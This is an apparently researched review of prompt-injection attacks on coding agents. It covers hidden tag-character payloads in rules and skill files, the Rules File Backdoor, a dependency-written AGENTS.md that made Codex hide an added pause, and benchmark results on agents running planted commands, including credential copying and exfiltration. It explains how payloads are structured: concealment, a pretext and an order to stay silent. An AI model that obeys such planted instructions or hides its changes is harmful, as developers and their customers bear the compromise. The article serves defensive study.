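| Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro; Grok 4 Fast; Qwen3 235B | By July 2026 | Followed it every time |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1; Codestral | By July 2026 | Followed it in fewer than half of trials |
| GPT-5 series; Qwen2.5 72B; Mistral Large and Medium; Llama 3 and 4 | By July 2026 | Never followed it |
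| Grok 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3.6 Flash | August 2026 | Followed it in all 18 trials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Showed no sign of it |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | Warned the user and did not act on it |

Twelve trials per model are enough to distinguish "always" from "never", but too few to estimate a rate. The July ratings draw partly on vendors' announcements and other people's reports, so some may describe older behaviour. Aiersilan and colleagues give no trial count for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

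Aiersilan and colleagues suggest that the Llama models and Mistral Large and Medium did not respond because their tokenizers lose the characters. That is doubtful for Llama 3, because Gao and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer preserves variation selectors. Most of these have code points just above those of the tag characters, and a tokenizer that keeps one group would probably keep the other. The model may have received the message but been unable to read it.

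### Why the results disagree

The results of the two experiments differ most clearly for Claude 4. Graves found almost no compliance without hints or tools, whereas Aiersilan and colleagues report compliance in every trial. Both tested the same generation of models, so model age doesn't explain the difference.

The difference between the hidden requests seems the most likely reason for much of the gap, although nobody has tested the same model on both kinds of request. Graves's instruction competed with the visible question, and a reply containing both answers didn't count as compliance. The classroom message asked for two additions to the reply, so the model could complete the assignment and also obey the hidden text. An attacker who wants one extra line in otherwise correct code is making a request more like the classroom one.

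The position of the text may also have mattered. Graves placed the zero-width message after the first word of a short question, while the classroom tool put its message at the end of the assignment by default. Graves also called the models directly through their APIs, whereas the classroom researchers used Anthropic's ordinary chat product, which may add its own instructions or tools.

When Aiersilan and colleagues added a short, visible instruction to ignore any injected instructions, the three models that had followed the hidden message in all 18 trials did so in only 2 of 17. This supports the idea that different system prompts produce different results. However, a developer can't simply tell a coding agent to ignore instructions in AGENTS.md, because the file exists to give instructions.

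Asking for a reply with no reminders and no extra lines was less reliable. In every trial, it stopped Gemini 3.6 Flash from following the hidden message, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed it in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five of six. In Grok's chat product, the displayed reasoning mentioned a conflict between instructions, which the model resolved in favour of the invisible one. The larger Gemini model was easier to steer than the smaller one, as was the larger of the two Qwen models, although the smaller Qwen was also older. Models that are better at following instructions may be more vulnerable, unless their makers also train them to treat hidden text as suspect.

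Neither experiment placed the message in an instruction file that a coding agent loads automatically. The classroom test comes close, because its hidden text was part of the user's message, and both Codex and Claude Code pass their instruction files to the model in the user's role. But the hidden request was harmless, and a model that adds a reminder about honesty might still refuse to run a command hidden in the same way.

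### Filtering by model vendors

OpenAI appears to remove tag characters before they reach its models. Embrace The Red wrote in 2025 that OpenAI seemed to be the only vendor to have dealt with the problem at that level. Aiersilan and colleagues also infer that OpenAI removes the characters, since the GPT-5 series did not respond to them.

The GPT-5.2 results in Reverse CAPTCHA suggest the same thing. With Python and either kind of hint, the model followed instructions hidden in zero-width binary in about 70% of cases, so it could decode invisible text. With the same help, it almost never followed instructions in tag characters, which are simpler to decode. A filter that removes tag characters but leaves zero-width ones would explain this better than the difference in tokenizers or training data that Graves suggests. Such a filter would also fit the near-zero result for GPT-4o-mini. That result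 conflicts with the classroom study's "every time" rating for the GPT-4 family, but the study's demonstrations may predate the filter.

Anthropic's products have changed more recently. In early February 2026, Claude Code ran a command hidden in a skill, according to Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*. When Rehberger tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether this was a deliberate fix, and the claude.ai chat product had no such protection for skills. By August, Claude Opus 5 was warning users in the classroom test. A warning is more useful to a developer than silent removal because it shows that someone has tampered with the file. But it depends on the model noticing the text each time, whereas a filter removes every character it covers.

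Claude Code may also filter some of its input. A developer outside Anthropic, who writes as zhanghandong, examined a reconstruction of its source code and describes a component for removing invisible characters. A comment in the code links the component to a security report about Claude Desktop, in which hidden text reached the model through an MCP server. If this reading is right, the success of the February attack suggests that the filter didn't cover skill files at the time. The August 2026 fix to Claude Code's approval dialog, listed in Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026), addressed a separate problem.

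In 2025, FireTail reported that attacks using invisible characters worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, described a calendar invitation with an ordinary title and hidden text that Gemini picked up when it read out the event. That October, Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported that Google had declined to filter the characters from Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person. That argument has some force for an assistant that only summarises a calendar, but it doesn't suit an agent that can run commands, because the hidden text can cause harm without persuading anyone.

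A company that builds a product on someone else's model can do its own text filtering. Sourcegraph did this for Amp soon after Rehberger's report in June 2025. A filter for tag characters takes a few lines of code, but AWS warns of a mistake in a commonly recommended Java version. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and an attacker can nest one pair of halves inside another. When the filter removes the inner pair, the outer halves form a new tag character. The filter therefore has to run repeatedly until the text stops changing, and AWS also removes any unpaired halves.

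Removing tag characters does little harm. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags, which hardly matters in a file of coding conventions. Zero-width characters are harder to remove safely, because some Indic scripts and many combined emoji need the zero-width joiner. Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that carry messages instead of deleting all zero-width characters. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service for AI applications, can block a prompt that contains tag characters but can't remove them, so AWS advises customers to check first that the filter doesn't reject legitimate text.

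## Demonstrations against Cursor, Copilot, Codex and agent skills

The experiments on invisible characters mostly gave models a chat message or a trivia question. Between March 2025 and April 2026, security researchers published three demonstrations in which a coding agent came across planted text during ordinary work. Two used invisible characters, one in a rules file and the other in a skill. The third used plain English in an AGENTS.md file that the developer didn't know she had.

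### The Rules File Backdoor

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes an attack that Pillar Security found while studying how development teams share configuration for AI tools. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer, but has to get one rules file into the victim's project, which could happen through a forum post, a pull request or a public collection of rules. The maintainers of such collections approve new entries on GitHub, whose pull-request pages did not show the hidden characters used in the attack at the time.

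According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, Pillar wrote a rules file that appeared to tell the agent to follow best practices for HTML5, the language of web pages, but also contained hidden text. A user then asked Cursor's agent to "Create a simple HTML only page". Cursor wrote the page and added a script tag that makes each visitor's browser download and run a program from a site the attacker controls. Cursor's reply to the user didn't mention the script. Pillar got the same result with GitHub Copilot.

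Karliner divides the hidden text, or payload, into three parts by function:

- Concealment: invisible characters keep the whole payload from anyone who reviews the rules file.
- Pretext: a short story gives the model a reason to comply. SC Media reports that the text presented the script as company policy and necessary for the project's security.
- Silence: an instruction not to mention the change keeps it out of the chat, where the user might have noticed it.

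Pillar did not report testing the attack with any of these parts removed, so it is unclear which were necessary. The model might have added the script without any story.

Karliner mentions zero-width joiners and bidirectional markers, but the invisible characters that carried the message were probably tag characters. The reference list includes an article on tag characters and Embrace The Red's tool for writing in them.

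That reference list also contains hidden text. The title of the link to the tool ends in about 60 tag characters, which spell out an instruction to print some emoji and tell a joke about getting hacked. A reader sees an ordinary link, but a model that summarises the page may receive the instruction. Pillar may have put it there on purpose, or someone may have copied it with the title without noticing.

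Karliner's claim that the attack gets past any human check and leaves no trace in the chat history or coding logs is too strong, because the script tag is in plain text in the finished page. A developer who read the page before accepting it could see the line, and Karliner advises developers to look for such unexpected external references. Karliner also lists worse things that a poisoned file could be used to request, such as weak encryption, login checks with gaps, and debugging code that leaks passwords. Pillar demonstrated only the added script, and a model might be less likely to weaken a login check.

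### Who is responsible for a poisoned rules file

Pillar reported the attack to both companies before publishing it. Karliner gives these dates, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Pillar reports the attack to Cursor |
| 27 February | Cursor replies that it is investigating |
| 6 March | Cursor decides that the risk is the users' responsibility |
| 7 March | Pillar sends more detail and demonstrates the consequences |
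| 8 March | Cursor repeats that this is not a vulnerability on its side |
| 12 March | Pillar reports the attack to GitHub, which replies the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions |
| 18 March | Pillar publishes |
| 1 May | GitHub starts to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text |

Pillar published its findings 20 days after first reporting them to Cursor and six days after reporting them to GitHub. The interval for Trojan Source was much longer, at 99 days, but neither Cursor nor GitHub had offered Pillar a patch to wait for.

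Cursor explained its reasoning more fully in 2026, in a dispute about a different flaw. Mindgard, another security company, had found that Cursor on Windows would run a malicious program named git.exe if it was in the top folder of a project the user opened. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) describes a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories, rules, tools and outside content to bring in, and Cursor provides controls to help them manage what they trust. Cursor's bug bounty programme generally excludes problems that depend on malicious material already being in the project.

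This reasoning applies better to a rules file than to git.exe. A rules file is meant to change what the agent writes, and Cursor can't determine from the wording whether a customer chose the rule or a stranger added it. The developer can also reject the finished code, as GitHub pointed out to Pillar.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* accepts shared responsibility as a principle but argues that software must show users the decisions it expects them to make. Mindgard believes a developer should be able to open a folder and inspect the code without running any of it. Mindgard is a party to the dispute, and it was writing about a program that ran without warning, not about text that a model followed. But its main argument also applies to hidden text, because a developer can read every line of a rules file before adding it to her project, as Cursor asks, and still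 not see the hidden instruction.

Cursor recommends Workspace Trust, a prompt that lets the user open a folder in a restricted mode. According to Cursor's *agent security*, as of October 2025, Workspace Trust is off by default and its restricted mode breaks the AI features. Cursor recommended a basic text editor for repositories that the user doesn't trust. Mindgard objects that customers must then give up the main part of the product to stay safe. Workspace Trust also does little against a rules file that a developer copies into her own project, because she already trusts that folder.

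The vendors' position is therefore reasonable for visible rules but weak for hidden ones. Nobody needs tag characters to write coding conventions, so an editor could remove or reveal these characters without judging what any rule means. GitHub accepted a similar duty in 2021, when it introduced a warning about bidirectional text. It extended the warning to other hidden text about six weeks after Pillar's publication, but the warning doesn't stop an agent from reading the hidden text.

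GitHub filters some of the input to Copilot cloud agent, a version of Copilot that can push changes to a repository on its own. According to its documentation, GitHub removes hidden characters, including text in HTML comments, from issues and comments before passing them to the agent. The documentation doesn't describe a similar filter for instruction files.

Cursor also changed its product eventually. Mindgard had reported the git.exe flaw in December 2025 and went public after more than six months without a fix, during which it counted nearly 200 Cursor releases. In August 2026, Cursor announced that its editor now finds Git through a checked path and rejects any copy in the open folder. It also admitted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner. Mindgard had argued that a bounty programme's scope only determines who gets paid, and that whether customers need a fix is a separate engineering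 question. Cursor in effect conceded this by fixing a flaw it had ruled out of scope. No comparable announcement followed for hidden text in rules files.

### A trusted skill with one hidden line

In February 2026, Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red copied a skill on security best practices from OpenAI's curated collection. He added a line of invisible tag characters near the top of the copy's SKILL.md and left the visible text as it was. The original in OpenAI's collection did not change, so a real attacker would have to persuade someone to install the altered copy.

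The hidden line told the agent to open its reply with a fixed phrase, download and run a script from Rehberger's website, and do nothing else in that turn. When the user invoked the skill, Claude Code printed the phrase and ran the command. The skill looked unchanged in an editor, so even a careful reading would not have revealed the line. The user could have noticed the irrelevant phrase once the skill ran. Rehberger included it to show that the hidden text had caused the behaviour. An attacker would leave it out and have the skill give its usual advice too.

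Rehberger had also turned on automatic approval for Bash, the tool Claude Code uses to run shell commands. This helped the attack, because the skill couldn't easily have given itself that access. A skill can list Bash among its allowed tools, but Embrace The Red notes that Claude generally still asked the user for permission. Rehberger ran the test before Claude Code made auto mode the default, so it doesn't show whether that mode's classifier would have blocked the command.

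The result depended on the product and the week:

| Product | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Bash commands approved automatically | Early February 2026 | Followed the hidden text and ran the command |
| GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model | By mid-February 2026 | Followed the hidden text |
| Claude Code, tested again | 10 February 2026 | Detected the characters and refused each time |
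| claude.ai | About the same time | Had no such protection for skills |

Embrace The Red reports results with skills only for Claude models and mentions no attempt on an OpenAI model, although the skill came from OpenAI. The GPT-5 models in the classroom experiment never responded to tag characters, so Codex might well have ignored the hidden line.

Rehberger gives no success rates. He found that reliability improved when he placed the text in several parts of the skill and added other prompt-injection tricks. He also got an agent to use tools by planting text only in a skill's description, but that worked less reliably and he didn't pursue it.

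The post includes no vendor's reply to this demonstration. Rehberger notes that all the major model vendors had received several reports about tag characters over the previous two years. The closest thing to a response was the change in Claude Code's behaviour, which may not have been deliberate.

### A dependency that writes AGENTS.md

Hidden characters help an attacker only if someone might read the file. In NVIDIA's test of Codex, the file didn't exist until the agent had started working. NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. It published the test on 20 April 2026, according to *AI Red Team*, its list of the red team's posts.

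The project was a small Go program that printed a greeting and used a library NVIDIA's team had written for the test. The library's one function returned whatever text it received, so the program worked normally. The function also checked for an environment variable (a named value that programs can look up) that is present where Codex runs. On an ordinary computer, the variable is missing and the library does nothing else, so a developer who first tried it on her own machine would have found nothing wrong.

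She then asked Codex to change the greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". Codex worked in a new isolated environment without internet access, where the library found the variable and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. NVIDIA attributes this to the build step. But in the code NVIDIA published, the library writes the file only when the program calls its function, so something must have run the program before Codex read the file.

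The planted file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program and not mention it in its reasoning, summaries or commit messages. Codex was also instructed to ignore the developer's request but use it as the description of the pull request. Codex added the pause, along with a code comment instructing any AI system that summarised the change to leave the pause out. The summary didn't mention the pause. NVIDIA attributes this omission to the comment and concludes that planted text can pass from one model to another. But the file already contained an instruction to describe only the original request, so the test doesn't show whether that instruction or the comment caused the omission.

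The pull request's summary matched what the developer had asked for, but the code didn't. In the version NVIDIA printed, the greeting is still "Hello, World!", so anyone who ran the program would wait five minutes and then see the old text. The pause was visible in the diff, the line-by-line record of changes, right below a comment with an instruction for AI systems not to mention it. The attack would fool a developer who accepts changes based on the summary alone, but probably not one who reads the diff.

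OpenAI raised this point itself on 24 July, when it asked how visible the change was in the diff and how much the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency. NVIDIA answered four days later that attackers could use AI to adapt their methods, and that checking diffs by hand has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, but maintains that agents still add to the problem of compromised dependencies, because a malicious library can now redirect the agent as well as run its own code.

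OpenAI's argument is stronger in NVIDIA's own example, because the library is part of the finished program and could have paused it for five minutes without Codex. In other cases, the agent lets an attacker do more than the library could alone. Code that the agent writes may reach customers even if developers use the library only for testing and never ship it. The agent's changes also stay in the project after someone removes the library. NVIDIA suggests that a poisoned pull request could run an attacker's code during GitHub's automatic checks, but it didn't demonstrate this.

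OpenAI's reply also assumes that the attacker has already run code in the project. A different attack, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, didn't need that. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Novee attacked automated agents in the vendors' own repositories through a single GitHub issue (a bug report or request). *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) explains that OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace. An attacker could get instructions into AGENTS.md during the first run, and the second run, which had more privileges, loaded them as trusted.

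This time OpenAI made changes. It split the workflow into isolated jobs and, according to Underhill, also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This is consistent with its earlier decision not to act, because that attack required a compromised dependency, whereas here a stranger with a GitHub account could get text into the file.

### One success and an unknown number of attempts

Pillar's demonstration proved that hidden text in a rules file can affect the code an agent writes, and one good example is enough for a vendor to start on a fix. But a model may respond differently to the same text on the next run, and the researchers did not report how many runs they needed for any of the three demonstrations.

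An attack that works in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a recording of that success looks just like a recording of an attack that works every time. Rehberger's remarks on reliability suggest that researchers also revise the planted text until it works. That is fair, because attackers can practise on their own copies of the agent too. But a published payload is then usually the best of several, and the unpublished failures would have shown what the agents resist.

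Demonstrations also go out of date quickly. Pillar's and NVIDIA's results are for products as they were in 2025, and neither write-up names the model version. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, shows how fast a result can expire. Waizman, who works for Backslash, a company that sells security for AI agents, tested Codex in a mode that runs without asking for approval. AGENTS.md contained an instruction to copy a file of cloud credentials to a temporary folder before every task. Asked only to say hello, Codex copied the file first and described this as a step the project required.

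By the time Backslash published the test in July 2026, current versions of Codex refused that command and stopped. Waizman suspects that a disguised command, or one split into several steps, might still get through, but does not report testing either. Repeating the published attack today would probably produce a refusal, but that would not show that Codex resists other wordings. In the original test, the copy of the credentials stayed on the developer's machine because network access is off by default in that mode, so the test did not demonstrate the "exfiltrating" mentioned in the article's subtitle.

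None of these tests measures how often attackers use the technique. Karliner warns that it could affect millions of people and cites a 2024 GitHub survey in which 97% of enterprise developers used AI coding tools. SC Media describes the 97% as respondents who said they had used generative AI, in and outside work. Under either description, the figure measures only how many people might be exposed to a poisoned file. Rehberger looked for real cases by scanning OpenAI's skills and a public collection for another agent, OpenClaw. Embrace The Red reports that the invisible characters he found were mostly parts of ordinary emoji, that a few were test cases for security scanners, and that none spelled out instructions.

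## Experiments with commands planted in rules and skill files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an early large experiment to measure how often attacks through rules files succeed. Their test system, AIShellJack, planted 314 different requests in rules files and logged the commands that Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran. SKILL-INJECT, a 2026 benchmark, ran similar tests on skills.

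### AIShellJack

The planted requests came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, such as copying stored passwords or creating extra user accounts. Red Canary publishes small test scripts for these techniques, which companies use to check whether their security software detects them. Liu and colleagues used the plain-language descriptions of the Linux tests, which covered 70 techniques, and removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" that might have triggered a refusal. For example, a description of an attacker compressing stolen documents became a neutral request to compress the user's home folder. The agent usually had to work out the command itself. When asked for cloud credentials, Cursor searched the whole disk and then narrowed the search to the home folders.

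The researchers put each description into a template with a heading that marked the step as mandatory, a note that it was for debugging, and an instruction to do it before any other work. They added the result to five rules files from a popular public collection, covering TypeScript, PyTorch, C++, browser extensions and Python web development. Each file had a matching GitHub project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. They then asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code) according to the rules, and gave it three minutes to respond.

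Both editors ran commands without asking for confirmation. Attacks on Cursor 1.2.2 in Auto mode, where the editor chooses the model, succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project, the researchers also compared two models in both editors.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% |
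| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives both figures for Gemini in Cursor, but only the lower one fits its breakdown of outcomes. Copilot resisted more often than Cursor with either model, so the editor mattered as well as the model. With Gemini, Copilot ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of cases, compared with 11.5% for Cursor. However, the researchers tested Copilot only on this project, and Cursor's rate varied by 17 percentage points between projects.

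The rate also depended on the type of request. Cursor in Auto mode complied with 91.1% of requests to gather information about the computer and 55.6% of requests to send data elsewhere. The second figure comes from only nine requests, each tried on all five projects.

### The heading and the excuse

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the template mattered by cutting it down and running 20 data-collection requests in Cursor's Auto mode. Successes fell to 0 or 1 out of 20 with two of the shortened versions.

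| Text around the request | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory heading and debugging remark | 15 |
| Mandatory heading only | 17 |
| Debugging remark only | 0 |
| Minimal framing | 1 |
| Full template, elsewhere in the file | 19 |

The paper concludes that attackers must frame a request carefully to convince the agent. More specifically, in its results the heading alone was enough, while the excuse alone achieved nothing. The difference between 15 and 17 could easily be chance, but the difference between 17 and 0 could not. Cursor seems to have responded to the claim that the step was mandatory, whether or not a reason was given. Pillar's Rules File Backdoor also included a pretext, but this result suggests that a pretext may sometimes be unnecessary.

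The developer's own request made little difference. Five versions of it each produced 15 to 19 successes out of 20, including one that asked only for a new README and didn't mention the rules.

### What counted as success

AIShellJack's scoring program compared the words in each command the agent ran with those in the expected command. It recorded a success if at least a fifth of the expected words matched, or if any match went beyond routine setup such as changing folders. It could therefore record a success when the agent had completed only part of the request. *ClawSafety* (2026), a test of a personal assistant, is stricter, counting only harmful actions that the agent fully completes.

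The loose rule inflated the results only modestly. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy. In 89.6% of the successes, the agent had carried out the whole request. If that share is the same for every editor and model, the rate of complete execution was about 37% to 75%, compared with success rates of 41% to 84% under the loose rule.

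A more serious problem is that some of the commands were harmless. One told the agent to overwrite the file that controls remote logins with its existing contents. Four of the five combinations of editor and model did this, but it gave nobody new access to the computer. The same agents might have refused to add an unknown person's key. A developer might reasonably want some of the other commands, such as listing the environment variables. The high rates are good evidence that these agents ran unrelated commands from a rules file, but weaker evidence that they would have run openly harmful ones.

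Liu and colleagues ran each test once, which is enough to estimate an overall rate from 314 requests but not to show how reliably any one request works. Both editors had full auto-approval, which they defend as common practice, adding that an attacker doesn't need it. When they changed the template so that the agent put the command into a source file, 277 of 314 tests produced code with the malicious pattern.

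### When the whole file is instructions

In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) point out that filtering data for instructions can't work for skills. Nearly every line of a skill is an instruction, so the filter would have to flag the whole file or nothing.

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers added a line to Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint presentations, instructing the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands while editing a slide, the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. That approval also covered the upload, which Claude Code's summary described as a backup.

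Claude's web application blocked the same script because it restricted network access. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude's reply contained a link whose address included a password from the last slide. The password would leak if the user opened the link. The network restriction didn't depend on detecting malicious instructions in the text, but it also didn't cover links the user might open. The paper gives no success rates for either attack.

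Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, extend the argument to two other kinds of defence. Some vendors train models to ignore instructions in tool results, but a skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions. Other designs fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, but skills are meant to add steps to that plan. Defending against malicious skills therefore requires deciding whether a particular instruction is acceptable, which may depend on facts outside the file.

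### SKILL-INJECT

SKILL-INJECT uses 23 skills and two kinds of planted instruction. The 30 obvious instructions would harm almost anyone, for example by deleting files, sending phishing messages to the user's contacts, or encrypting documents and removing the originals. The 41 context-dependent ones could be legitimate. For example, copying every document to a central server is routine if the company owns the server but theft if an attacker does. Pairing the instructions with ordinary tasks gives 202 test cases, of which 76 are obvious and 126 are context-dependent.

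The researchers ran the context-dependent cases with no security policy, with a policy that forbade the action, and with a policy that permitted it. An agent should follow the planted instruction if the policy permits it, so a high rate of doing so is the correct result in that condition. A separate model judged each run from the agent's output, its files and a record of its shell commands.

In the table below, the first three results columns cover context-dependent instructions and the last two cover obvious ones.

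| Model | No policy | Policy forbids | Policy permits | Obvious, one attempt | Obvious, at least one success in several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 66.9% | 89.7% | 73.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 70.3% | 54.3% | 79.0% | 75.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67.9% | 47.4% | 64.7% | 56.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 54.0% | 72.5% | 58.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 38.1% | 33.1% | 41.5% | 83.3% |
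| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 48.2% | 51.4% | 61.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 33.1% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.6% | 42.4% | 41.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% |

Forbidding the action helped most models but never stopped the attacks, and it made no clear difference to Haiku 4.5. The models also followed many of the obviously harmful instructions. Sonnet 4.5 followed a larger share of those than of the ambiguous ones.

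Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction less often when a policy allowed the action than when one prohibited it. In one run, the model described the permission as part of a prompt injection attack. Schmotz and colleagues count this as a loss of usefulness, because the policy did authorise the action. But the permission was a block of text worded as a demand for compliance, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't try to make it look innocuous. The effect of a policy is also hard to compare between vendors, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI received it in the system prompt, while Codex received it in AGENTS.md, which has less authority.

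The last column shows how much an attacker gains from trying different skills, tasks and positions in the file. The researchers also ran a version that changed only the position. In that test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed only 22.2% of the instructions in at least one of five positions. This is puzzling because its rate for a single attempt was 75.3%, and extra attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success. The five-position test covered fewer than half as many cases, which may explain part of the gap. According to the paper, the two tests with several attempts also aren't directly comparable because they used different sets of instructions and different judge models. Since the choice of cases and judge may affect the results this much, small differences between models in the table mean little.

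Attackers succeeded more often when they hid the harmful part in a script that the skill told the agent to run. Their success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description raised the average success rate for three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. The paper's prose gives different averages for both comparisons, but they also show increases.

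As a defence, the researchers asked models to review each skill and say whether they would recommend it. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and only 5.9% of the poisoned ones. Yet when working as an agent without a policy, the same model followed about half of the context-dependent instructions. A model may recognise a suspicious line when asked about it and still obey it during a task. The reviews could also be too strict. Sonnet 4.5 rejected more than half of the clean skills, and Opus 4.5 rejected nearly all the altered skills even when a policy permitted the added action.

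A later paper, *SkillSecurer* (2026), quotes the benchmark's range for Opus 4.5 as 7–17%, well below the February 2026 figures above, possibly because it used another version of the benchmark.

### Newer models and stricter measures

AIShellJack's rates are for mid-2025 products. In a 2026 article, Liu and colleagues repeated the range of 41% to 84% but didn't test newer models. No other published study appears to have rerun the same requests on current versions of Cursor or Copilot. Several 2026 experiments cover newer agents, but with different attacks and definitions of success.

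Hao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill, Two Masters*, come closest to repeating SKILL-INJECT. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 25 SKILL-INJECT tasks, using an attack that combined a planted script with changes to the skill's instructions and description. They checked prepared files and mock services for actual harm, such as a deleted file or an altered record. In 44.7% of cases, at least one of two attempts succeeded, which implies a success rate of between 22% and 45% for a single attempt. The agent read the script's source code in about half of the runs and voiced suspicion about as often. They used this attack as a baseline for a new method, which succeeded more often.

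Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put malicious code in a project's build and test files instead of its instruction files. They counted a success only if a planted secret reached their mock server. In 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the rate depended heavily on the task:

- 45.5% when the user asked the agent to run the tests;
- 24.9% when the user asked it to install and build the project;
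- 14.8% when the user asked for a new feature;
- 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix.

In AIShellJack, by contrast, changing the request had hardly any effect, probably because Cursor loads a rules file for every kind of task, while a poisoned test file does nothing until the agent runs it. Zhu and colleagues also gave some agents rules against running unverified code. Those agents warned the user more often, but the attacks' success rate did not clearly fall, partly because the warning often came after the code had run.

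At the other extreme, Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, report success in about 96% of runs for Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% for Qwen Code. A run counted as a success if a majority of three judge models found that the agent had attempted or committed to the harmful command. For Qwen Code, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict, and Yang et al. warn that a single judge could have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

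| Study | Planted in | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Rules file | Commands that partly or fully matched the request | 41–84% |
| Schmotz and colleagues (2026) | Skill | A judge model found evidence that the agent had followed the instruction | 41–79% in the table above, context-dependent, no policy |
| Yang et al. (2026) | Skill | Most of three judge models found an attempt or commitment to run the command | 72–96% |
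| Hao and colleagues (2026) | Skill and script | The specified harm occurred in at least one of two attempts | 44.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Build and test files | The secret reached a mock server | 9–46% |

The two studies that checked for an actual effect have the lowest maximum rates, but they also used different models and attacks. The table can't show whether agents improved between 2025 and 2026. Sonnet 5.5 often inspected scripts, which is a promising sign for one product, but measuring any improvement would require running the same test on old and new models.

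An attack can fail without the agent noticing anything wrong. In Yang et al.'s experiment, the agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of runs. In most of the other failures, the agent overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without committing to run it. Similarly, in many of the failed attacks in *SkillHarm* (2026), the agent never used the poisoned file. Attack success rates in that study reached 86.3% in one setting, and explicit refusals were rare, although Claude models refused most often. An agent that gets better at using skills could therefore become easier to attack.

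Models that resist attacks in other settings may still follow malicious skills. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), none of 140 handwritten attacks on browser agents succeeded, but handwritten skills often got coding agents with the same models to carry out harmful actions. This isn't a direct comparison, because the coding agents worked with a simulated shell and the two sets of attacks were different. The results do fit the argument that a model can more easily reject an instruction on a web page than one in a file it is supposed to follow.

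## Experiments on steering the code an agent writes

A planted command does its damage while the agent is running, but an attacker can also target the code the agent leaves behind. If a poisoned rules file gets an agent to write a weak login check, the developer commits that code under her own name, along with the feature she asked for. Colleagues then download it, and customers may run it. Deleting the rules file later doesn't fix the code the agent has already written.

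Precautions against harmful commands, such as confirmation dialogs, don't stop an agent from writing flawed code. But more has to happen before flawed code hurts anyone. The developer has to accept it, someone has to release it, and in many cases the attacker then has to find the flaw in the running product. Experiments that stop at the agent's output measure only whether the agent writes flawed code, not whether any of these later steps happen.

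### Four kinds of planted flaw

| Flaw | Illustration | What a reader of the code would see |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped dependency | A program imports a package called `charts_x` instead of the well-known `charts` | An unfamiliar name |
| Weak cryptography | A program encrypts records so that identical blocks of data look identical after encryption | A normal call with one poor option |
| Missing validation | A download page uses a file name exactly as the visitor typed it | Nothing unusual, because the flaw is an absence |
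| Extra network call | A web page loads a visitor counter from an outside address | An additional address |

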